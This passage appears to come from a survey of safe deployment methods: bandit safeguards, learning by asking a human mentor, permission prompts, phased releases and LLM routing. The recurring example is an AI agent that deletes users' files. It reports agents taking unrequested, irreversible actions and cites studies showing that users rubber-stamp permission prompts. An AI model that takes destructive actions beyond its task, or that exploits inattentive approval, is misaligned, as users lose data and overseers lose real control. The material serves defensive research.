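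### Where the deletions happen

Suppose the company uses Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, where committing means giving the session to the autonomous agent and abstaining means giving it to the careful agent. The company measures rewards relative to the careful agent's average of 0.60. If every session carries the same risk of a deletion, the autonomous agent has the higher average on every input, so the best policy is to commit every time.

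Abstaining helps if the danger depends on the task. Suppose again that 1 session in 2,000 carries a 10% risk of a deletion and the rest carry none, and that all the dangerous sessions involve an unusual type of disk. Committing on such a disk earns about −50 on average. If L really is 1, these disks must be at least 50 units from the origin, far outside a trusted region of radius 13.8, so the algorithm never commits on them and no one loses any files.

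The safeguard fails if the dangerous tasks look familiar. Suppose the agent instead misreads a common folder name, equally often and with the same risk. The average reward now drops by 50 between neighbouring inputs, so the assumption that L is 1 is false, and the algorithm commits on these tasks. Even if they all fall into a bin of their own, the upper limit would typically fall below 0 only after about 2,800 of them, because the allowance for chance has to cover rewards from −500 to 1. A million sessions contain only about 500, so about 50 people lose their files, the same number as with no safeguard.

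If the company assumed a noise level of 1, one deletion would usually be enough to close the bin. But the proof, like the one for Conservative UCB, would not cover a reward of −500.

A survival bandit would not protect these users either. Suppose the company starts with 400 points of capital and gives every session to the autonomous agent. The company is ruined if a deletion occurs within the first 150 or so sessions, before its capital exceeds 500. The chance of ruin is about 0.8%, including the small risk of two deletions in quick succession later. In more than 99% of runs, the company survives and its capital grows, while the agent keeps deleting files at the same rate.

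## Does asking a human for help make learning safe?

Most of the learners described so far find out that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Liaw and Plaut's learner can also abstain, but it still learns about familiar inputs by trial. A learner that can ask a person may find out that an action deletes files without trying it, because the person may already know.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) works out how much safer a learner can become by asking a human for help and how many questions it has to ask.

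### Multiplying instead of adding

In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

If every round carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over a million rounds is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so a catastrophe is more likely than not. Yet the learner's average regret, compared with someone who is always safe, is only one millionth per round. If the run were ten times longer and the risk per round a tenth as large, the average regret would fall tenfold and the chance of a catastrophe would still be 63%. Sublinear regret therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Regret of order √T over a million rounds would let the individual risks add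 up to 1,000, which makes a catastrophe practically certain.

Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as the planned run gets longer. Total regret can't shrink during a run, but it is smaller for longer runs because the learner sets its level of caution according to how many rounds it expects.

In the file-deletion example, the careful agent's payoff is 1 in every session and the autonomous agent's is 0.99995. Over a million sessions, the autonomous agent's payoffs multiply to about e^(−50), and no number of completed tasks can make up for that. A company with many users may still find this measure too crude, because it treats a run with one deletion the same as a run with fifty. Adding up the risks instead gives the expected number of deletions, and Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound for that sum.

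### The mentor

The learner can ask a person, called the mentor, for help. The mentor then shows what they would do with the current input, and the learner does it. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The learner has to bring regret down to zero while asking for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

The learner never observes a payoff, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The company therefore doesn't have to choose a score, such as −500, for a deletion.

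Answers about past inputs help only if they carry over to new ones. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalization. For a current input x and an earlier input x′,

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's earlier action adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe.

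In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure of distance based on size alone would violate the assumption. To satisfy it, the measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L or how the inputs are encoded, but it needs to measure how far a new input is from the nearest relevant old one.

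### Why a limited number of questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can have regret that approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In this worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof draws each input at random between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is which, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about its neighbours.

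Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, and there it picks the wrong action about half the time, or in roughly 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, because local generalization limits how steeply the risk can rise within a narrow section. On average, this leads to about 11 catastrophes, and the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding them all.

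The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about each one. With a million, the risk within a section would be so small that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### Asking about whatever looks unfamiliar

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem assumes instead that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The VC dimension is one measure of simplicity. It is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in a class can produce every combination of answers. The class "use the careful agent if the task touches more than k files", with k unknown, has a VC dimension of 1. In the construction, the VC dimension equals the number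 of sections, which grows with the length of the run.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, each with a weight, and a record of the inputs the mentor has answered.

1. With a small fixed probability, the learner asks the mentor whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every candidate rule that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action the rule proposes.
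3. It searches its record for the nearest input on which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If that input is closer than a set threshold, the learner takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the record.

Step 1 limits how often the learner is wrong, and steps 3 and 4 limit how much harm a wrong action can do. The mentor chose the proposed action on a very similar input, so by local generalization it can't be much more dangerous than the mentor's current choice, even if the two actions differ.

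With one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and L equal to 1, the threshold is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner disagrees with the mentor in about 100 rounds, and each disagreement adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01. The learner asks about 100,000 questions, nearly all of them the random ones in step 1. Questions about unfamiliar inputs are rarer because every answer makes the surrounding inputs familiar.

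Both guarantees weaken as the number of dimensions grows. The table uses the same simplification for a million rounds.

| Dimensions | Added chance of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

In one dimension, the logarithms multiply the first figure by more than 100, so the bound is above 1, and therefore useless, until the run lasts several million rounds.

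The theorem also requires that the inputs not concentrate too heavily on a few points. For classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter form of simplicity, the theorem holds even if an adversary picks the inputs. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if a rule can be learned when mistakes are repairable, a learner that can ask for help can also learn it when they aren't.

### When a mistake changes what comes next

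In that model, the learner's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, but a company also wants its agent to complete tasks. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning with a reward to maximise, including settings where some changes can't be undone.

They measure regret by starting the mentor and the learner in the same situation and letting each act separately. If the mentor ends up in Heaven and the learner in Hell, the learner's regret includes all the reward it misses from then on.

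The proof splits regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the learner meets, and the loss from having reached worse situations. An early mistake can affect every later round, so the second part can be as large as T times the learner's total regret from the catastrophe model, where T is the number of rounds. If that total stayed at 0.1, the bound on lost reward would grow in proportion to T. The total has to go to zero for the average loss per round to vanish, so subconstant regret matters even to a company that cares mostly about reward.

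The same "ask if unfamiliar" algorithm achieves this with slightly different settings. Each round is worth up to 1 point of reward. Over a million rounds in one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks about 32,000 questions and loses at most about 32,000 points. In ten dimensions, both figures rise to about 530,000.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Its list of candidate rules takes a lot of computation to produce, and it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which researchers do not know how to build. Plaut and colleagues expect starting from a set of recorded examples would considerably reduce the number of questions.

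### Pessimism about possible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an older approach that doesn't use a measure of distance. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds, each a complete model of how observations and rewards respond to actions, and updates the probability of each world as it learns. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is.

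1. The agent takes the most probable worlds, in order, until together they cover more than a share β of the total probability.
2. It scores every plan by the plan's expected reward in the worst of these worlds, and prefers the plan with the highest score.
3. It draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would earn more in that world than the best plan's score plus a random margin, the agent asks the mentor to act.
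4. It also asks if every plan scores zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds even if nobody describes the event in advance or recognises it when it happens.

The proof constructs a second world that is identical to the true one until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, the data fit both worlds equally well, so their relative probability doesn't change. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second world among those it considers, and any plan that causes the event scores zero there. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

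The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If that initial probability is 1 in 100,000, keeping this bound at 1% requires a β of 0.9999999.

This guarantee is close to what the company wants for an agent that has never deleted a user's files, and it doesn't require any deletions in the data. However, the protection ends with the first deletion, even if the mentor causes it. The guarantee also assumes that the true world is on the agent's list, and computing the probabilities for realistic lists takes far too much computation. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods for these reasons. Their algorithm needs only distances and a class of rules, but it isn't guaranteed to outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent can outperform its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin although heads earns twice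 as much as tails, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### Do people read the prompts?

Both approaches compare the learner with its mentor, so their guarantees are only as good as the mentor's judgement. In current AI agents, the closest equivalent to a mentor is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked about a whole task than about a single command.

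A controlled test measured attention more directly. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and the firm replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Independent replication would be valuable, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, though, because they were equally low at the start.

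People without a software background do better but still allow many unrequested actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. Twelve of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Some may not have minded, since the timesheet wasn't theirs.

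Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 81.4% of the rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. Most of the rules therefore left the decision until the assistant asked, and this group blocked fewer such actions than users who had no rules.

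Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these experiments suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Deletion worried them more than most requests, with 69.2% saying they were less likely to allow it and 23.4% saying they never would.

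Reading a prompt may not be enough to catch a harmful action. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often review works.

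Cohen and Hutter described a related weakness in 2020. A mentor who would never cause a disaster by their own actions may still fail to recognise that someone else's actions are leading to one. In their model, as in Plaut and colleagues', the mentor chooses the action. With a permission prompt, the human has to judge an action the agent has already chosen, which is harder.

### The file-deletion example

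Suppose an engineer acts as mentor, sending ordinary tasks to the autonomous agent and any task on an unusual disk to the careful one. If the autonomous agent deletes files on unusual disks, Plaut and colleagues' learner asks for help with the first such disk, because it is far from anything in its record, and learns the exception without anyone losing a file. If the danger lies in a common folder name, the task looks familiar and the learner usually doesn't ask. It then depends on its random questions to find out that the engineer treats these tasks differently.

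Suppose the company uses permission prompts, with users as the mentors. The table assumes that the autonomous agent handles a million sessions, that a prompt appears before each of its roughly 50 deletions, and that the measured rates still apply.

| Who reviews the deletion | Share stopped | Users who lose their files |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 50 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 48 |
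| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 43 |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 65% | 18 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 6 |

Only the automated check would keep deletions under the cap of 1 in 100,000 sessions, or 10 per million. The rates probably won't carry over exactly, because a command that looks dangerous to a researcher may be easier to spot than a misread folder name.

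Careless approvals would do more harm if an algorithm learned from them. Plaut and colleagues' learner would record a wrongly approved deletion as the mentor's choice and repeat it on similar tasks without asking. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the same approval would set a precedent for deletions, which the agent had avoided because it had none. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

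Asking less often should help, given how quickly the testers' attention fell. Plaut and colleagues' learner asks less often in longer runs, but even in the easiest case it needs about 100,000 answers in a million sessions. The company could spread the questions over many users so that nobody tires, but users would give different answers, and the proof assumes a single mentor who follows one fixed rule.

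## How do companies limit the damage of a bad release?

Some deletions will get past both users and automated checks. The more people have the new agent when the first deletion happens, the more can lose their files, so companies rarely give a new version to everyone at once. In a phased release, a small share of users gets it first. At each stage, the company compares the users who have the new version with a randomly chosen group that still has the old one, then expands the release, waits for more data or switches everyone back.

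### What a fixed schedule leaves to chance

The simplest phased release follows a timetable. For example, Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for updates (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023, *Balancing Risk and Reward*). A company has to choose such a timetable before it has any results.

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn's teams rolled out changes when they could choose any stages. In 2015 the teams used more than 300 different sequences of stages. The average experiment had four stages of about six days each, and teams waited almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%.

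A slower rollout isn't always safer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Releasing it to 10% of users for two weeks loses as much money as releasing it to everyone for 1.4 days, while releasing it to 50% for two days loses as much as releasing it to everyone for one day. The slower plan loses 40% more money, and only the faster plan produces enough data to detect the loss.

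Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) compared rollout schedules at Uber in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*. They simulated 200 releases per schedule using data from a harmless release, then repeated the simulations with the new version's results made about 5% worse on average. Each release moved up a stage every day unless an hourly test found that the new version was worse.

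Two of the four schedules were fixed. A third made each stage large enough for the test to detect a 5% change. The fourth used the largest stage that kept the probability of losing more than a set amount at or below 10%.

| Schedule | Hours to full release, harmless change | Hours to detection, harmful change | Harmful releases that lost more than the set amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 67 | 58 | 12% |
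| Fixed: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 63 | 52 | 22% |
| Enough data to detect a 5% change | 60 | 54 | 14% |
| Limited probability of a large loss | 52 | 44 | 12% |

The two fixed schedules differ only in their second stage. Doubling it saved four hours on a harmless release but nearly doubled the share of harmful releases that went over the limit, a trade-off that nobody could have worked out from the timetable alone.

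The fourth schedule was the fastest and exceeded the limit no more often than the slower fixed schedule. On purely simulated data, however, it exceeded the limit in 10% of releases, compared with 5% for the slower fixed one, because it uses up the risk the company allows. Zhao and colleagues caution that the ranking can change with the settings.

### LinkedIn's risk score

LinkedIn had already replaced its teams' guesses with a formula. SQR, which stands for speed, quality and risk, calculates the risk of moving to the next stage as

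relative change in a metric × share of users the change affects × share of users in the next stage

Suppose a new feature lowers a metric by 4% among the users it affects, it affects half of all users, and the next stage of the release would include 10% of all users. The risk is 4% × 50% × 10% = 0.2%, which the company compares with the tolerance set by the metric's owner. The calculation uses a minimum value for both user shares, so a terrible change counts as risky even if it reaches few people.

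Each day, a statistical test classifies the risk as below the tolerance, above it or still unclear. If the risk is below, the release moves to the largest acceptable stage, out of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. If it is still unclear after seven days, Xu and colleagues assume there is no effect and recommend expanding. They accept a 20% chance of expanding a release that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking one that is not, because LinkedIn has other systems that identify bad experiments quickly.

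In a replay of 484 past experiments, the method expanded 71% of them to half of all users in a median of 12 days, about half the time the teams had taken. It stopped the other 29% before they got that far. Its recommendations came quickly and rarely changed as more data came in, but the replay did not show how much harm they would have prevented.

### One loss budget for the whole release

SQR and Uber's schedules assess risk separately at each stage, so neither limits the overall chance that something goes wrong. Li and colleagues set a single loss budget B for the entire release and a tolerated chance δ of exceeding it. The loss is the total reward that users of the new version would have earned with the old one, minus what they did earn. A conservative bandit's budget grows whenever the bandit plays the baseline, but this budget can grow only if the new version beats the old one.

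This is a risk-of-ruin constraint, where ruin means using up the budget. To meet it, the company divides δ among the stages. The chance of getting through all of them without ruin is at least the product of the chances for each one. With a δ of 5% over five equal stages, each stage may therefore carry a risk of

1 − 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 1.02%

The company doesn't have to divide δ evenly or fix the number of stages in advance. It can hold back part of δ for later, which helps if engineers expect to fix problems along the way.

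### From past results to the next stage

For each stage, the algorithm chooses how many users get the new version.

1. The company sets the stage's share of δ and how much of the budget the release may have used by the end of the stage.
2. The algorithm estimates each version's mean reward, starting from a prior guess and moving towards the observed average as data arrive. It also estimates how much rewards vary.
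3. For a stage of m users, it calculates a bell curve for the release's total gain or loss by the end of the stage. It has to estimate what users of the new version would have done with the old one, because nobody can observe that.
4. It picks the largest m for which the chance of exceeding the budget is within the stage's share. This only requires solving a quadratic equation. The limit is half of all users, the split that gives the most precise comparison.
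5. If no m passes, nobody gets the new version in that stage.

When the stage's share is 1.02% and the full budget is available, step 4 requires

expected gain − 2.32 × standard deviation ≥ −B

The standard deviation combines random variation in individual outcomes, which grows with √m, and uncertainty about the two means, which grows with m. At the start, the uncertainty about the means is larger. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, B was 500, δ was 5% over ten stages, and the prior guess was very vague. The formula then allows only 13 of the first 500 users to get the new version. If the two versions perform equally well in that stage, about 200 users can get the new version in the second.

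### How well it worked in simulations

Li and colleagues simulated new versions that were better than the old one, worse, or worse at first and then improving. Larger values of the budget B and of δ led to faster releases. In the improving case, a release with a small budget and a low δ could fail to reach half of all users, and holding back some of the budget for later stages helped it grow faster. They also tried a Thompson sampling algorithm designed for clinical trials, which started too aggressively or grew too slowly, depending on its tuning. It also went over the budget, which it had no way to take into account.

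They then reconstructed a six-stage LinkedIn release, using simulated users because privacy rules prevented access to individual data. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen the stages without a budget in mind, but their schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm produced with a budget of 1,500, of which only 400 was available in the early stages. A company could use the method to find out how much risk its past decisions implied.

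Simulations tested the guarantee on 5,000 releases for each of five kinds of outcome, with δ at 5%. For four of them, including yes-or-no and heavy-tailed outcomes, only about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget. The guarantee failed for the fifth, in which the new version got worse at every stage, because the algorithm plans each stage from the results of earlier ones. The proof for outcomes that don't follow a bell curve also assumes that the new version's effect doesn't worsen between stages and that the estimated variance is accurate or too high.

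### Stopping a release that has gone wrong

A company has to choose the size of each stage and notice harm while the stage is still running. If engineers repeat an ordinary statistical test every few minutes and stop at the first significant result, they get many false alarms. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often they check.

Netflix uses such a test for what engineers call canary tests, in which a small group of users gets a new version first. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain the method in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. For each version, it calculates the share of observations at or below every possible value, with a margin of error of

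0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/a)) / n)

Here n is the number of observations, and a is half the accepted chance of a false alarm because there are two versions. The margins hold for all n at once. If the ranges for the two versions stop overlapping at any value, the test alerts the developers. If the ranges rule out a difference as large as a tolerance the developers chose, the test ends and the release can continue.

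Comparing whole distributions can reveal harm that comparing averages would miss. A new version of the Netflix app might leave the average wait before a film starts unchanged but make very long waits more common, which hurts people with slow connections most. In one real test, this method detected longer waits after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing. According to Lindon and colleagues, Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

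*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortens canary tests by adjusting for known differences between devices, and illustrates the method with Netflix-style streaming data. In *Let Them Peek* (2026), Perini, Garrard and colleagues at Meta propose checking results at a limited number of planned times, which takes less data than a test that has to be valid at every moment. They warn that the guarantee holds only if teams act on the result immediately, and that teams often wait to check other metrics.

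Some harms take time to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) adapts sequential tests to such cases and applies them to a canary test in which devices ran out of memory. AI models add another difficulty because the data they work on can change during the release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on phased releases under these conditions.

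Companies can also test a new system before it puts any user at risk. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how the developers of a conversational assistant first ran the new system on requests that the old one was still answering. They then gave it a small share of live traffic, expanded by region and language, and kept the old system ready throughout. For an agent that acts on a user's computer, the first stage would have to run on a copy of the user's files.

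### The file-deletion example

Suppose the company uses Li and colleagues' method to release the autonomous agent, with a budget of 300 points and a δ of 5% over five stages. In the first stage, the agent handles 1,000 sessions, completes 660 and deletes nothing. The company knows from long experience that the careful agent completes 60% of its sessions. The chance of no deletion in 1,000 sessions is 95%.

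From these sessions, the company estimates the variance of the autonomous agent's reward at 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22. The true variance, with deletions included, is

0.66 + 500²/20,000 − 0.635² ≈ 12.8

which is 57 times larger. Using the estimate, the algorithm finds that no stage would be too large and gives the autonomous agent to half of all users. If the company has 100,000 sessions per stage, the agent handles 50,000 of them and deletes the files of 2.5 people on average. With the true variance and the same observed average, the next stage would have been only about 1,200 sessions.

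Even 1,200 sessions would break the guarantee, because these rewards don't follow a bell curve. One deletion subtracts 500 points, and the extra tasks completed so far add back only about 130, so the net loss of about 370 exceeds the budget of 300. The chance of a deletion in that stage is about 6%, but the stage's share of δ allowed only a 1.02% chance of exceeding the budget.

The simulation with heavy-tailed outcomes doesn't settle the matter because outcomes as bad as a deletion are too rare in it. A deletion is about 140 standard deviations below the autonomous agent's mean. The simulation would produce an outcome that far below the mean about once in 500 million users, rather than once in 20,000 sessions.

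In a larger release, the constraint fails in a different way. After about 3,300 sessions, the agent has completed enough extra tasks to keep the loss from one deletion within the budget. From then on, extra completed tasks can offset lost files, as with a conservative bandit.

### Does the non-Gaussian extension help?

An appendix to Li and colleagues' paper extends the method to outcomes that don't follow a bell curve by using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Under this inequality, the chance of a result at least k standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). For a stage share of 1.02%, the company therefore needs a margin of 9.8 standard deviations instead of 2.32.

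This fixes the problem with the shape of the curve. With the true variance, the next stage would have about 80 sessions and a 0.4% chance of a deletion. But the company doesn't know the true variance. With the estimate of 0.22, the next stage would have about 2,400 sessions and an 11% chance of a deletion that would use up almost the whole budget.

The extension also lets the company choose the statistical model, which could include deletions before any have happened. Suppose the model lists −500, 0 and 1 as possible rewards and starts each count at 1, as M-CVTS does. After 1,000 clean sessions, the estimated deletion rate would still be about 1 in 1,000, and the next stage would have four sessions.

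The company could do better by budgeting for 10 deletions and ignoring completed tasks, which the extension also allows. Extra completions could then no longer offset lost files. If the company starts by treating every deletion rate as equally plausible and keeps each stage's share of δ at 1.02%, the release could grow by about 58% per stage as long as nobody loses files. Growing from 1,000 sessions in total to 100,000 would take about ten stages without deletions, which raises δ for the whole release to about 10%.

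This version suits the example best, but no published test supports it. Li and colleagues say that preliminary simulations with bell-shaped outcomes were satisfactory, but they leave the numerical results for future work.

### Stopping at the first deletion

Monitoring tools built for common failures would not catch the deletions either. Netflix's test, run on the agents' rewards with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would need about 15 billion sessions with each agent to detect a deletion rate of 1 in 20,000. SQR's score is undefined for deletions because it divides by the old version's average, which is zero for the careful agent.

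A simpler rule is to switch everyone back after the autonomous agent's first deletion. If 1% of users have that agent and both agents are equally likely to delete files, the first deletion would happen to one of those users only 1% of the time, so a single deletion in that group is strong evidence against the autonomous agent.

Suppose the company has 100,000 sessions a day, moves up one stage per day and checks for deletions every evening.

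| Day | Share of users | Chance that the first deletion happens that day | Average deletions that day, if the release gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5% | 21% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20% | 47% | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 2% | 5 |

On average, about 1.8 people lose their files by the end of the fifth day. If the company gave the agent to everyone and switched back after one day, the average would be 5. With a million sessions a day, the same schedule would lower the average from 50 to about 2.5.

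With only 10,000 sessions a day, however, the agent would have a 68% chance of reaching every user without any deletions. The schedule also depends on the company hearing about each deletion on the day it happens. If the first affected user doesn't open the folder for a week, the release will have reached everyone by then. Switching back to the careful agent would not restore the deleted files.

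## What happens when bandits choose which AI model answers?

In a phased release, everyone eventually gets the same version. Many companies instead keep several AI models running and use a router, which is software that picks a model for each request, usually to save money by sending easy requests to cheaper models. A router that learns from results as they arrive is a bandit algorithm, and each model is an arm.

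*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out that developers train most routers on data in which every large language model (LLM) answered every question, but a router in use gets feedback only on the model it chose. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (2025) treats routing as a bandit problem with a spending limit. In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use people's preferences between pairs of answers.

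### The same model from different hosts

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters and anyone can run it. Most routers ignore the choice between these hosts. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared hosts on math word problems, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks, with 100 to 150 questions per task.

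The table gives their results for two hosts of the model Llama-3.3-70B. Prices are per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Task | Cheapest host ($0.21) | Degraded host ($1.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems with several steps | 96% correct | 56% correct |
| General knowledge | 81% | 78% |
| Programming | 84% | 63% |

The degraded host costs six times as much and scores nearly normally on general knowledge, so neither its price nor a knowledge test would reveal the problem. Across the models tested, more expensive hosts were faster but not reliably more accurate. He and colleagues repeated the measurements 13 days later and found that the cheapest acceptable host had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases, although prices had barely moved.

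All the requests went through one intermediary, so the study can't show whether the wrong answers users get come from the host's hardware, its software or the intermediary.

### Avoiding the bad host partly by luck

He and colleagues had recorded every host's answer to every question, so they could replay the word problems and see how any algorithm would have performed. A version of Thompson sampling that weighed accuracy against price nearly matched the best host's performance within hundreds of questions and avoided the degraded host.

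They attribute this partly to luck. The degraded host was expensive, so its price counted against it before the algorithm had any data on its accuracy. If it had been the cheapest, an optimistic algorithm would have tried it early, on real users' questions.

### How FACET admits a host

Their own router, FACET, does not let users be the first to try a host.

1. It starts with an anchor, a trusted host that serves every request until another one qualifies.
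2. When a cheaper host looks attractive, FACET sends it test questions and scores the answers. Users' requests still go to the anchor.
3. It certifies the host for one task at a time. The host needs at least 12 scored answers, an accuracy within 8 points of the best host's on that task, and an accuracy no more than 3 points below the task's floor. In the main experiments, the floor is 5 points below the best host's accuracy.
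4. It sends each request to the cheapest host certified for that task.
5. It keeps scoring the answers that users receive and removes a host whose accuracy drops.

If the best host is right 96% of the time, a new host must score at least 88%, which means getting at least 11 of 12 answers right. A host that is right 56% of the time has about a 1% chance of reaching that score.

In step 5, FACET keeps a running score for each host that measures how much better a drop in accuracy explains its recent answers than no drop would. For a host certified at 96%, a wrong answer adds about 1.25 to the score and a right one subtracts 0.11, but never takes it below zero. FACET removes the host when the score passes 4.6. If the host's accuracy suddenly fell to 56%, removal would take about ten scored answers.

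### What each safeguard contributes

He and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time. The table gives the share of users' queries that went to a host below the floor.

| Situation | Full FACET | Without the anchor | One certificate for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap host is bad from the start | 0.0% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| A certified host gets worse later | 0.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| No cheap host is seriously bad | 1.2% | 0.0% | not tested |

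In the last column, the host was safe on two tasks and bad on the third. The good results hid the bad ones, so the router certified the host for all three tasks. In the bottom row, where there was no cheap bad host to guard against, the anchor brought no benefit.

Continuous monitoring matters most when a host gets worse after certification. A simpler router that retested all hosts every 400 queries sent 17.3% of queries to a host below the floor. Adding FACET's monitor cut this to 0.45%, about the same as FACET. But FACET spent far less on test questions, because it tested only the cheaper hosts that had not yet qualified.

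The monitor is designed for sudden drops. When a host declined gradually, the monitor let 5.3% of queries go to a host below the floor, compared with 1.3% for the best competing method.

### Wrong task labels

Certifying hosts by task requires the router to know each request's task. When all task labels were correct, no queries went to a bad host. The share rose to 2.2% with 10% of labels wrong and 4.7% with 33% wrong, still below the 6.7% for a single certificate.

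FACET sends requests that fit no known task to the anchor. This kept exposure at zero even when half of requests were of an unknown kind, while assigning them to the nearest known task exposed up to 3.4% of queries. The test assumed that something else had already identified these requests as unknown, which is itself a hard problem.

In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on similar wording, because "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb" are worded alike but differ in risk. Their bandit picks the standing instructions that a model receives with each request, and it scores usefulness and safety separately. It combines evidence from two groups of requests only if the groups look alike on both scores. It still picks the instructions with the highest weighted sum of the two scores, so it can choose a less safe answer if that answer is useful enough.

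### Judges that are too lenient

FACET also needs a person or another AI model to judge whether answers are right. Random mistakes by the judge mainly cost money. When 20% of judgements were flipped at random, no queries went to a bad host, but only because the anchor handled at least 95% of the traffic.

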